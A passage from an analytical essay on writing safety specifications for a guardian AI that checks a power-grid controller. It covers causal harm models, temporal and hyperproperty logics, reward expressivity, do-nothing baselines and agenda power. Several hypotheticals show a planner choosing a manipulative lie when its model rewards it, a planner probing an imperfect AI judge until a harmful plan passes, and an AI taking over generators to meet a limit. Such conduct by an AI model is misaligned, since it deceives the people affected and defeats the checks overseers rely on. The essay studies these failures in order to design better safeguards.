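On this evening C, F and D all equal 1. If C were 0, D would still be 1 because of the fault. Holding F at its actual value makes no difference. The controller therefore didn't cause the loss of power, and by this definition it did no harm.

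We can add a variable, K, which equals 1 if the fault cuts off a household that still has power. The equations become K = min(F, 1 − C) and D = max(C, K). That evening, K = 0 because the household was already off when the line came down. If we change C to 0 while holding K at 0, D becomes 0. So the controller did cause the loss of power, and if the default is to have power, it harmed the household.

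The two models agree about D for all four combinations of C and F, so no experiment on those three variables could show which model is right. Still, K records a real fact, which the paired-situations test would detect. A fault at five to six and a fault at five past six give the same values of C, F and D, but the controller is to blame only in the second case. A grid operator facing a claim for damages would have good reason to prefer the three-variable model.

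The result also depends on the definition of causation. Halpern and Hitchcock use an earlier one, which also allows a tester to hold other variables at values they didn't have, within limits. Under that definition, both the controller and the fault are causes in the three-variable model, but the fault is no longer a cause once K is added. In their own example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Both throws count as causes until the modeller adds variables for whose rock hits it, and then only Suzy's does.

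Adding a value to an existing variable can have the same effect as adding a variable. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer's standard allows drivers ten seconds to respond to an alert, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and injures him. If the model allows only two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he would have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a third action and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. A model that lists only the actions the manufacturer allowed therefore makes the verdict on the car more lenient.

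Beckers and colleagues don't see this as a defect. They intend their definition to locate a disagreement, not to settle it, and they don't expect there to be "a unique 'correct' model". This is reasonable for a court, where Bob's lawyer can propose a different model, but more worrying for a guardian AI, which must reach a verdict using one model before anyone is hurt.

The main rival definition has a similar weakness, and each side's complaint about the other seems fair. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object that the definition by Beckers and colleagues is too permissive because it lets people choose any contingency that results in harm. Beckers and colleagues reply that their rivals' definition lets a modeller tailor the result by choosing which causal paths count.

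Modellers are not free to reach any verdict they like, however. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding variables one at a time and checking whether the verdict changes. If it stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. If it keeps switching, a lawyer could fairly attack any single model in the series. They suspect that an extra variable changes the verdict only when it opens a new causal path, as K does by adding a route from C to D. A designer could run this check before fixing the vocabulary, though it gives evidence, not proof. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) describes the existing rules of thumb for choosing variables as "certainly not definitive".

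### Can a guardian AI prevent manipulation without describing it?

Some harms are hard to describe in any variables. One commenter on Dalrymple's list suggested that AI-powered "memetic warfare", a contest of engineered ideas and propaganda, could leave all humans effectively insane. A specification to check for this would need a test for whether an AI-generated argument was leading people towards something wrong. The commenter thought nobody could write such a specification without first specifying human values or solving fundamental problems about how philosophy should be done.

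Dalrymple replied that his design doesn't require it. The powerful AI system only proposes a controller and argues that the controller meets the specification. It never argues with people about values. People settle the moral questions earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants no smarter than they are.

The controller itself could still spread propaganda once it is running. Dalrymple relies on two provisions to steer the search away from such controllers. The first penalises plans that make the world diverge from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI system had acted. The second is Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour, so that the model allows for a wide range of reactions instead of predicting one. He argues that under those conditions the best way to limit the worst-case divergence is to leave people alone. He concedes that someone could misuse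 the design by replacing this uncertainty with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language.

Suppose the planner in the power cut example can also send text messages. An honest request to save electricity would reduce demand by 0.1 megawatts, while a false warning that household wiring may catch fire would reduce it by 0.3. If the planner's model predicts these responses, a search for the smallest power cut would lead it to choose the lie. If the model instead specifies only that demand after any message will be between 0 and 2 megawatts, the worst case is 2 megawatts for both messages, so the lie has no advantage. Dalrymple is right that a planner has no reason to manipulate people if its model assigns no benefit to the effects.

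But the verifier uses the same model, so it receives identical forecasts for the honest message and the lie. By the basic result, no rule about their effects can block one and permit the other. If the planner chose the lie for an unrelated reason, such as its shorter length, the guardian AI would let it through. The model also predicts no benefit from the honest message, so the planner gives up a harmless way to keep the lights on.

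If a modeller assumes that people might do anything, the worst case for every plan includes somebody sabotaging a substation, and the penalty no longer favours leaving people alone. To restore that preference, the modeller would have to specify that messages widen the range of possible reactions more than silence does. That is already a small theory of influence, and somebody has to choose its terms.

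The commenter then asked how Dalrymple would define "divergence", given that any useful action has side effects that spread unpredictably. Another participant suggested that propaganda might be unnecessary, because the design already presupposes global agreement, and that short time limits would make changes to people's values less likely. Both points may be true, but neither defines divergence. If designers measured it in megawatts, they would miss a mass delusion that left demand unchanged. To detect the delusion, they would need variables for beliefs. A weaker form of the commenter's objection therefore still holds, because Dalrymple has a plausible way to remove one motive for manipulation but no way for the guardian AI to recognise manipulation.

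### A claimed proof that no specification of harm is complete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely if the definition of harm lies outside the specification. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless. Its entropy, H(O), is the average uncertainty about that classification, in bits. Write S for the specification. The mutual information I(O; S) is the number of those bits that the specification supplies. Young's theorem is

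I(O; S) < H(O)

which means that some uncertainty about harm always remains.

Young only sketches a proof, arguing that because O is external to the specification, it contains information the specification lacks. Since a perfect specification would lack nothing, Young concludes that no specification is perfect. The first step assumes the conclusion. A definition can come from outside a specification and still appear there in full. For example, a statute might define an unlawful power cut as one that leaves a registered medical household without electricity for over an hour, and a specification with the right variables could copy that definition exactly. The theorem also fails in the trivial case where no situation is harmful, because both sides are then zero.

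Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values for better-aligned systems. But a specification that permitted every harmful plan and blocked every harmless one would get the maximum score of 1, since anyone could tell which plans were harmful by reversing its verdicts. Young acknowledges that critics could challenge the assumptions about external reference and that a division into harmful and harmless may be too crude.

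The information measure is still useful for judging a particular model. If plans A and B are equally likely, and O records whether a plan disconnects the 20 households, then H(O) is 1 bit. The model state is the same for both plans, so it provides 0 bits about O, and a specification that uses only the model state can't provide more. Adding *d* to the model makes the full bit available. The gap comes from the choice of variables, and designers can close it for any harm that people can define and measure.

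Young's worry is more convincing where people haven't settled the definition. In one of the preprint's examples, a robot follows all its rules but causes psychological harm, and its defenders then say that psychological harm was never one of the categories. We don't need a theorem to see that this could happen.

### Do people choose vocabularies or discover them?

All of this assumes that designers choose the vocabulary. Perhaps good vocabularies are discovered, as temperature was, and any competent modeller would end up with much the same one. If so, it would matter far less who the designers were.

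Wentworth (2021) makes this idea more definite in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that the physical world contains subsystems whose effects on distant things can be fully summarized with a small amount of information. It also holds that most high-level human concepts are summaries of this kind, so a wide range of minds and AI systems should learn similar ones. Wentworth argues that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does, but calls the hypothesis an empirical claim that nobody had the tools to test at the time.

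*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a related result. Alice and Bob each build a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, or *latent*. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chose, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

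Alice's latent has to satisfy two conditions. *Mediation* means that once she knows the latent, X₁ gives her no further information about X₂. *Redundancy* means that she can work out the latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Temperature approximately satisfies both, because she can work it out from either region, and once she knows it, the detailed motion in one region gives her almost no information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a *natural latent*.

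The conditions are sufficient because Bob's latent must also mediate, so everything X₁ and X₂ have in common passes through it. That includes Alice's latent, since either observation alone determines it. The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's latent can be a function of his in both cases only if each observation determines it. If the conditions nearly hold, Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's.

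The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to divide the world into those two parts, and use latents that account for the whole connection between the parts. It also requires a natural latent to exist, and Wentworth and Lorell say that one doesn't always. Their examples of natural latents are the temperature of a gas, the bias of a die and the slowly changing part of a random process, none of which involves a value judgement.

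This reply works well for some terms in a safety specification. A ventilator leaves traces in a household's overnight electricity use and in hospital records, so "medically dependent household" might be roughly a natural latent. Two teams that studied both sources would probably arrive at compatible versions of the term, and a nurse who proposed it would lose little when an engineer formalised it. Dalrymple hopes for something similar when he proposes grounding high-level specifications in physical phenomena, which he expects to stay robust even if AI changes the world dramatically. He adds that connecting human concepts to those phenomena is the hard part.

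But a vocabulary can consist entirely of natural terms and still be incomplete. Megawatts are about as natural as a quantity can be, since the substation and the household meters give the same total. A model that used only megawatts still left out the 20 households. Emphasizing what is relevant far away may even make such omissions more likely. If a woman's ventilator stops, the rest of the grid is almost unaffected, so a good summary of her district for grid purposes would leave it out.

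Contested concepts such as dignity are harder still. Suppose two residents agree about every fact of a three-hour power cut, including that the operator gave no warning. One thinks the silence insulted people's dignity and the other doesn't. They can make identical predictions, so the theorem's first assumption holds, but their disagreement isn't about which hidden variable explains the observations. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* calls the social sciences "a notable exception" to the pattern of simple summaries, and suggests they may be the best model for human values.

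One could try to apply the theorem to dignity by treating people's verdicts as the observations, with X₁ as the verdicts of one community and X₂ as those of another. There may be a natural latent behind the verdicts where the two communities reliably agree, but redundancy fails where one community's verdicts don't reveal the other's. Natural latents would then capture only the part of dignity on which the communities agree.

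## Testing what the specification language cannot say

Suppose the designers fix every gap that the paired-situations test exposed. Their new world model records each household by the hour, including its power, postcode, equipment and residents. It also covers the operators, the weather and every way the grid can fail. The specification language could still be too weak to express what stakeholders want.

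To find a distinction the specification language cannot express, the tester looks for two whole systems, one acceptable and one unacceptable, such that every formula true of the acceptable system is also true of the unacceptable one. If such a pair exists, no rule in that language can allow the first system and forbid the second.

### Keeping an option open

The equal-treatment rule for the two districts was a formula of *linear temporal logic*, or LTL. An LTL formula describes a single *run*, which is one complete history of the system. Besides G for "always", the logic has F for "eventually" and X for "at the next step". If household 7 has a ventilator and each step is an hour, the rule that it never goes without power for more than an hour becomes

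G(off₇ → X on₇)

In words, whenever household 7 is off in one hour, it is on in the next. A plan satisfies the formula if every run the model allows under that plan satisfies it.

Stakeholders might also want a guarantee that no plan ever makes it impossible to restore the grid's supply. Suppose two grids are both dark. Operators of the first can restart a power station in any hour or leave it off. The second grid's restart equipment has burned out, so it will stay dark whatever anyone does. Only the first grid meets the requirement. But the second grid's only possible run is to stay dark forever, and the first grid has that run too, if operators never restart the station. Any LTL formula that holds for every run of the first grid therefore also holds for the second, so no LTL formula can express the requirement.

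The nearest LTL formula, G F on, means that supply always comes back eventually. This is too strong, since the working grid fails it just because the operators might never act.

*Branching-time* logics solve the problem by letting a formula refer to all possible futures (A) or to at least one (E). In computation tree logic, or CTL, the requirement is

AG EF on

which means that at every point on every future, some continuation restores supply. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005), a paper on translating between the two families, uses a formula of this shape as an example. "The operators can always switch the AI system off" has the same structure, so the limit matters for more than electricity.

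In CTL, however, "possible" means only that some continuation exists, and the one that restores supply might depend on a storm passing. Alternating-time temporal logic treats the operators, the AI system and the weather as players in a game, so a stakeholder can require that the operators have a strategy that works whatever the others do. CTL also cannot express "a household that keeps asking for reconnection keeps getting it", which is easy to write in LTL. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both CTL and LTL.

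### Treating like cases alike

A rule might require that households alike except for postcode be treated alike. A controller breaks this rule if it leaves a household's power on when the postcode is northern but cuts it when the postcode is southern, with everything else the same. Yet a fair controller that never cuts this household's power could produce the northern run, and a fair controller that cuts it whatever the postcode could produce the southern run. Any check that examines runs one at a time and accepts both fair controllers must therefore accept the unfair one too.

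In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave the name *hyperproperties* to requirements on a set of runs taken together. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced a logic for them called HyperLTL. Their examples come from computer security. One is *observational determinism*, which requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, so that an observer learns nothing about the secret inputs. If the postcode takes the place of the secret, the rule becomes

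∀π ∀π′ (same(π, π′) → G(off_π ↔ off_π′))

This means that for any two runs π and π′ that start out identical except for the household's postcode, the household is off in one exactly when it is off in the other. CTL* also has quantifiers over futures, but Clarkson and colleagues show that when a CTL* formula introduces a second run, the first drops out of scope, so the formula can't compare them.

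Someone has to decide what must match for two households to count as the same. If the list includes the feeder, the cable that supplies a group of streets, two households in different postcodes may never count as the same, and then every plan passes, however unfair. A grid engineer could have a good reason to include the feeder, since feeders carry different loads. Before stakeholders accept such a formula as protection, they should ask to see one pair of runs that it compares.

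In a shortage, some households must lose power while similar ones keep it, so treating them alike may have to mean giving them an equal chance of keeping it. Checking that rule requires comparing probabilities across runs, which Clarkson and colleagues left for future work. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable* (2023) mentions several logics that other researchers have since designed for such comparisons, though how much computation it takes to check them is only partly known.

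### Taking turns, and other problems with rewards

Much AI research states objectives as rewards instead of logic. A *Markov* reward function assigns each step a number based on that step alone, and the AI system tries to maximise the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose shortages come every Monday and Tuesday, and stakeholders want the districts to take turns. They don't mind which goes first. Let V(NS) be the total reward for always cutting the north on Monday and the south on Tuesday, and so on for the other three policies. If Monday's cut doesn't change Tuesday's state in the model, then

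V(NS) + V(SN) = V(NN) + V(SS)

because both sides add up the same rewards. If both turn-taking policies scored higher than both unfair ones, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward puts turn-taking first.

This adapts an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. Another example in the paper is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

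A designer can repair the turn-taking case by having Tuesday's state record which district the controller cut on Monday. A reward for cutting the other district then works. So the limit comes from the reward and the choice of states together. The repair can require far more states if the reward has to depend on long histories, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

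Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for any finite environment and task, either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They ran it on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the gaps also occur outside contrived cases. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer with one good reward for the winter grid and another for the summer grid may therefore be unable to combine them into one.

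*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later extended the list, replacing single counterexamples with exact conditions for when Markovian rewards can express each of these three classes of task. The rule about restoring supply is a modal task because it concerns what could happen as well as what does happen.

Switching to another formalism doesn't remove the problem. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, checking for all 289 ordered pairs whether one can express everything the other can. Several of the practical formalisms, including LTL, can each express an objective that the others can't. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so a single formula can't rank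 three fully predictable plans from best to worst, such as plans that cut off zero, one and two dependent households. A long-run average can make that ranking, but it ignores anything that stops after a finite time, so a grid with one disastrous year scores the same as an otherwise identical grid without it.

One result bears directly on guaranteed safe AI. A regulator might treat every plan with less than a 0.001 chance of disaster as equally acceptable. No expected score over histories can express that objective, because the expected score keeps improving as the chance of disaster falls further below the threshold. Applying a further function to the expected score solves this.

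Anyone whose preferences can't be represented by an expected score over outcomes violates at least one of four axioms of rational choice, according to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether this means that such objectives are irrational or that the axioms are wrong. Thresholds have a good engineering defence. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification to be something a system can satisfy completely, because once it has done so, it is under no pressure to keep optimising.

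### What checking costs

Designers restrict specification languages partly because a verifier has to check whatever people write. The standard algorithm for CTL takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. For LTL, the time is also proportional to the size of the model, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the length of the formula, so ten extra operators could multiply it by about a thousand. Most formulas are short, though, and LTL tools perform well in practice.

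The size of the model is usually the greater difficulty. If each of the 2,000 households can be on or off, the grid has 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰². Verifiers can avoid listing them all, but an engineer would understandably prefer two numbers. Adding computers doesn't fully solve the problem either, since *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* explains that even CTL checking probably can't be split efficiently among many processors.

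Hyperproperties multiply the states a verifier has to check. To compare two runs, it can put two copies of the model side by side, which turns 1,000 states into a million pairs. Comparing three runs produces a billion triples. The structure of the rule affects the memory needed even more. The postcode rule uses "for all runs" twice, and Clarkson and colleagues put such rules in the class that needs the least memory, where the amount grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. A rule of the form "for every run there is another run such that..." may need memory that grows in proportion to the model's size or faster, and each further switch between "every" and "some" can add another exponential. If the number of switches is unlimited, no fixed number of nested exponentials can bound the memory needed. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) contrasts this with CTL*, which needs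 only polynomial memory, and leaves the search for fragments that are easier to check as an open problem.

Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype that checked three security rules on models of up to 10 states in about ten seconds or less, but it could not handle models with 1,000 states. Better tools followed, and *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) lists the model checker MCHyper and the runtime monitor RVHyper.

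The shape of the model can also make checking easier. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) reports that checking HyperLTL needs only logarithmic memory on models shaped like trees, and polynomial memory on models that never return to an earlier state. A plan for a single day can be laid out as a tree, which can reduce the memory needed to check the postcode rule, but if two things can happen in each hour, the tree has about 17 million branches by the end of the day.

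Finkbeiner (2021), in *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains that designers can extend HyperLTL with quantifiers over propositions or with branching time, but if they add both, no algorithm can check every formula. Nor can any algorithm decide, for every HyperLTL specification, whether any system could satisfy it, so a panel that drafts 30 such rules may have no sure way to find out whether they contradict one another. The panel can avoid this by writing every rule, like the postcode rule, with "for all runs" and never "there is a run", because an algorithm can test such rules for consistency.

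### Telling cost from habit

The postcode rule doesn't switch between "every" and "some", as the hyperproperties that are hard to check do, so "hyperproperties are intractable" is not a good reason to reject it. Checking the rule may still take too much computation on a very large model, but so may checking an ordinary LTL rule.

Computing time is an even weaker excuse for leaving out the rule about restoring supply, because CTL can state the rule and is among the fastest logics to check. The software is a more likely obstacle. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* notes that designers often prefer linear-time notations, and that well-known tools such as SPIN accept specifications in that form. The preference is reasonable, since many engineers find linear formulas easier to write and a misunderstood rule can be worse than a missing one. But it is a matter of training and tools, and a stakeholder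 can respond by asking for a second tool.

Markov rewards are used partly because efficient learning methods exist for them, whereas Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their ranking is tractable in general. They also observe that many methods for learning objectives from people assume a Markov reward from the start, because the learned model outputs one number per step. Such a method would turn a resident's view about taking turns into something else, without anyone having decided to reject it.

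To find out whether designers leave out a rule because checking it takes too much computation or just out of habit, a tester can ask them for the least computationally demanding logic that can express the rule, the number of states in the model, and the result of a timed attempt to check the rule. If computation is the obstacle, the rule should become checkable on a smaller version of the model, say ten households and one evening. If the designers have never tried that, they probably haven't measured how much computation the check needs.

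### Harm compared with doing nothing

ARIA's candidate language can describe much more than single runs. Its recurring example, which Ammann repeated in the 2026 thesis, is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Even when everyone agrees on what "nothing" means, this baseline omits two large categories of harm.

In an invented example, if the controller does nothing during an evening power shortage, automatic switches disconnect whole streets, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a medically dependent household goes without power for more than an hour. Under the rule, a plan may add at most one percentage point to that risk. Plan C leaves the risk at 30 per cent. Plan D costs the same, routes the cuts around the 20 households, and reduces the risk to 2 per cent.

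Both plans pass. Over 50 such evenings, plan C would lead to harm on about 15 and plan D on about one. The harm on those 15 evenings doesn't count against plan C, because it would have happened anyway and the controller's failure to prevent it on 14 of them is an omission. The guardian AI therefore has no reason to prefer plan D, although every stakeholder would.

The wording of the comparison also matters. Suppose plan E protects household 7, which would otherwise have faced the whole 30 per cent risk, but transfers that risk to household 12, which would have faced none. The total risk does not increase, so a rule about the total allows the plan. Dalrymple's 2024 version concerns harm to somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed, so it blocks the plan because household 12 now has a 30 per cent chance of being harmed.

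The baseline also needs a date. If "doing nothing" each evening means leaving the grid as the controller left it the night before, the controller can add one percentage point of risk every evening and pass each time. After 30 evenings, the risk will have doubled to 60 per cent.

There is still a good reason to use the baseline: doing nothing always satisfies it, which isn't true of an absolute limit. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the best available plan reduces the risk to 8 per cent. The guardian AI must then block every plan, leaving the households with the original 30 per cent risk. A powerful AI system could also meet an absolute limit by taking over the hospital's generators or forbidding people to travel. A rule that a system can satisfy by leaving the world alone is appealing when people don't yet trust that system. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related conservative rule,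 under which an AI system must have no incentive to influence the outside world.

A second rule could require a plan's total risk to be within one percentage point of the lowest among the candidate plans. This would recover much of what the baseline misses. Plan C would fail when plan D was available, and the 8 per cent plan would pass when nothing better existed. But a guardian AI could no longer judge plans one at a time. It would need a set of candidates, and whoever generated that set would gain some power over which plans passed.

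### From no specification to a complete one

Formal notation is only one way to specify safety. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column gives examples of their levels for the power cut.

| Level | How people specify safety | In the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They don't | The controller's plans take effect unchecked |
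| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions and preferences | A panel looks at sample plans and objects to some |
| 2 | Rules in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Do not endanger anyone who depends on medical equipment" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | G(off₇ → X on₇) |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply some human concepts | A similar formula, with a network deciding which households are medically dependent |
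| 5 | Formal rules that AI systems write in parts, with humans auditing every part | An AI system drafts 500 clauses, and nurses and engineers check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm to health that applies to any plan |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context | No shortage raises a question that the specification leaves open |

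The levels are ranked by assurance, and ranking them by openness would give a quite different order. At levels 1 and 2, a resident can introduce a new concept by saying a sentence. At levels 3 to 6, she needs somebody to formalise it or train a network on it. Level 7 would leave nothing out, but nobody has a method for reaching it. Stakeholders who expect their main concern to be one the designers haven't thought of may therefore have reason to prefer a lower level, even though it gives less assurance.

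### Rules in ordinary language

Large-scale specifications similar to Level 2 already exist. AI companies publish long documents in ordinary language about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A guardian AI could use such a document if a language model judged each proposed plan against it.

This benefits stakeholders considerably. A district nurse can write "do not disconnect anyone who depends on medical equipment" in a minute, without learning a formal logic or waiting for a new variable to be added. She can also use words that no engineer has defined, such as "dignity" and "fair warning".

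But the interpreting model now determines what the words cover, such as whether "medical equipment" includes a fridge full of insulin, a stairlift, or an electric wheelchair that has to charge overnight. Its answers will depend on its training data and on the choices of the people who trained it. In that sense, those people design the vocabulary, even if they have never heard of the power-cut planner. An investigator can find the line in a formal definition that excludes stairlifts and the name of the person who wrote it, but with an interpreting model she can only collect answers and guess at the pattern. If the operator replaces the model with a newer version, what counts as medical equipment may change even though nobody has edited the rule.

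Formal rules have a version of this problem too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people disagree about borderline cases of "harm". A formal definition settles those cases in advance and in public, though perhaps badly, while a model that interprets the term settles them one at a time.

Ordinary language also doesn't make up for a poor world model. If the interpreting model receives only *n* and *s*, it can't distinguish plan A from plan B, however well it interprets the nurse's sentence.

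Errors become more serious when another AI system is searching for plans that pass. Suppose the interpreting model wrongly approves 3 per cent of harmful plans. If a planner submits 50 different harmful plans, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. This can happen even if the planner was not designed to cause harm, because it may simply keep revising a plan until one version passes. Dalrymple and colleagues explain the general problem using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy for harm that works well in normal situations may fail when a system optimises against it.

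Designers can narrow the interpreting model's discretion. They could test it on a few hundred borderline cases, publish the answers, and repeat the test whenever they change the model, so that residents can object to particular decisions. They could also move to level 4 and let a network decide only which households are medically dependent, while a formula determines what follows from that classification. The operator could then tell each household how the network had classified it, and a resident with a stairlift could appeal before the next shortage. Translating plain-language rules into formulas before deployment goes further, because it leaves nothing to interpret during a shortage.

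### Which language each value needs

A stakeholder or auditor can use this table to check a proposed language. The right-hand column lists choices that look adequate but aren't.

| Kind of value | Example | What the language needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something must never happen | No ventilator goes without power for over an hour | LTL or CTL | A cap on the average |
| Repeated requests must keep succeeding | A household that keeps asking for reconnection keeps getting it | LTL or CTL* | CTL |
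| An option must stay open | Supply can always be restored | CTL, or alternating-time logic if particular people must be able to do it | LTL |
| A risk must stay below a limit | Less than a 0.001 chance of a blackout | Probabilistic temporal logic | An expected score, which keeps rewarding further reductions |
| Fewer harms are better | One household cut off is better than two | A reward, or a ranked list of rules | A single LTL formula |
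| People take turns | The district spared on Monday takes the cut on Tuesday | LTL, or a reward with memory | A Markov reward over states that don't record Monday |
| Like cases are treated alike | The postcode makes no difference | HyperLTL, with a published list of what must match | LTL, CTL or CTL* on a single copy of the model |
| Like cases get equal chances | Similar households face the same odds of a cut | A logic for probabilistic hyperproperties | HyperLTL |
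| The AI system makes nobody worse off | No harm to anyone who would otherwise have been unharmed | Counterfactual comparison person by person, with a dated baseline | A comparison of total risk |
| The AI system prevents harm when it can | The planner routes cuts around the 20 households | An absolute limit, or a comparison with the best available plan | The do-nothing baseline alone |
| People disagree about what a concept covers | Cuts respect people's dignity | Ordinary language or a learned term, with published verdicts and a human who hears appeals | A formal proxy that nobody outside the design team has seen |

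## Calculating what control of the vocabulary is worth

A tester who finds that a world model has no term for medically dependent households still has to judge how much the omission matters, and to whom. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what people gain by deciding which questions others get to settle, and economists have quantified a simple version of the problem.

### Agenda power

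For *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied how New Haven made decisions about redevelopment, schools and political nominations. For each decision he recorded whose proposals succeeded, whose failed and who vetoed what. He counted the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power" that such a count misses a second kind of power, which people exercise when they limit decisions to topics that can't hurt them. Lukes (1974), in *Power: A Radical View*, sets out the dispute and quotes their central claim that anyone who "consciously or unconsciously" raises barriers to airing a conflict in public has power.

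Suppose a researcher applied Dahl's method to a panel that sets thresholds for the power-cut planner. The minutes would show residents winning some votes and the grid operator winning others. The engineer who chose to record only *n* and *s* never attended a meeting, so her score would be zero. Bachrach and Baratz would look for complaints that never reached the minutes. They thought an investigator could uncover these by asking around, and the 20 households with medical equipment would be easy to find. But if nobody has a complaint, public or private, they presume that everyone agrees.

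Lukes thinks this stops too early, because power can also work by shaping what people want, so that no complaint arises. A panel that has spent a year reading charts in megawatts might stop thinking about streets. But, as Nelson Polsby had argued on Dahl's side, an analyst who claims to know people's "real" interests can dismiss anyone who disagrees, so no evidence could prove the analyst wrong. With a vocabulary, the tester can partly avoid this problem by describing the missing option to the panel and asking whether they would have wanted it. If they say yes, their earlier silence is poor evidence that they accepted the omission.

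### A proposer who wants 100

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out how much a person gains from being the only one who can make a proposal. Its typical case is a school superintendent who puts a budget to the voters. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect.

Suppose the fallback is 20, the median voter wants 50, and the superintendent wants 100. Assume voters dislike a budget that is 30 too high as much as one that is 30 too low. The median voter then prefers any budget between 20 and 80 to the fallback, and is indifferent between 20 and 80. The superintendent proposes 80. Everyone who wants 50 or more votes for it, so it passes.

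If rival proposers had competed for votes, the budget would have been 50. Being the only proposer is therefore worth 30 to the superintendent. In general she gets

2 × (median voter's ideal) − (fallback)

as long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal and the result is no more than she wants. With a fallback of 40 she gets only 60. With a fallback of 0 she gets the full 100, because the voters' alternative is to have no schools. Romer and Rosenthal drew the odd-looking conclusion that voters may be better off if the superintendent can raise some tax without asking them, since a decent fallback weakens her threat.

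The fallback can depend on historical accident. Oregon law based it on a figure related to the school district's 1916 spending, plus 6 per cent a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low 1916 figure would end up with higher budgets, and were preparing to test this when they wrote.

The formula assumes that voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. Without that assumption, a worse fallback still never reduces what the proposer gets, but the median voter may not be the one who decides. In an example with three voters and a bridge, the voter whose consent the proposer needs changes four times as the old bridge gets better.

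### From a proposal to a menu

Unlike the superintendent, the designer of a world model usually makes no proposal. Stakeholders choose freely among the options she has left them, but she has often removed the others before anyone has told her what the stakeholders want. Stakeholders also may not know that a missing option exists, whereas the school voters know that a budget of 50 is possible and that nobody has offered it to them.

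*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) models a proposer who doesn't know what the other side wants and may offer a menu of options instead of one. The other side picks from the menu or vetoes all of it. If the proposer expects the other side's ideal to be nearer the status quo than his own is, his best menu is roughly everything between the status quo and his own ideal. On the school scale, the voters could pick any budget from 20 to 100, and a median voter who wants 50 would get 50. The superintendent would lose her advantage of 30 because she is afraid of a veto.

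This is encouraging for stakeholders who can veto a world model and whose wishes are hard to predict. A second, less encouraging result is that the proposer offers a shorter menu when he thinks the other side probably agrees with him, because he is less afraid of a veto. A panel known for siding with the grid operator might therefore get fewer options from it than a less agreeable panel would.

Kartik and colleagues assume that the proposer knows what he wants and removes options from the menu to get it. We can keep the stakeholders' choice fair and remove one option to see what a missing term does when the designer has no such plan.

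### Four plans and three groups

In this invented example, group A represents the northern district, group B the southern district, and group C employers with premises in both. They are choosing a standing plan for power shortages. If they can't agree, automatic switches disconnect whole streets, an outcome each group values at 0.

| Plan | A: north | B: south | C: employers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
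| P1: cut only the south | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 |
| P2: cut only the north | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| P3: equal cuts, with no say over which buildings | 5 | 5 | 6 | 150 |
| P4: equal cuts, empty buildings first | 7 | 6 | 7 | 294 |

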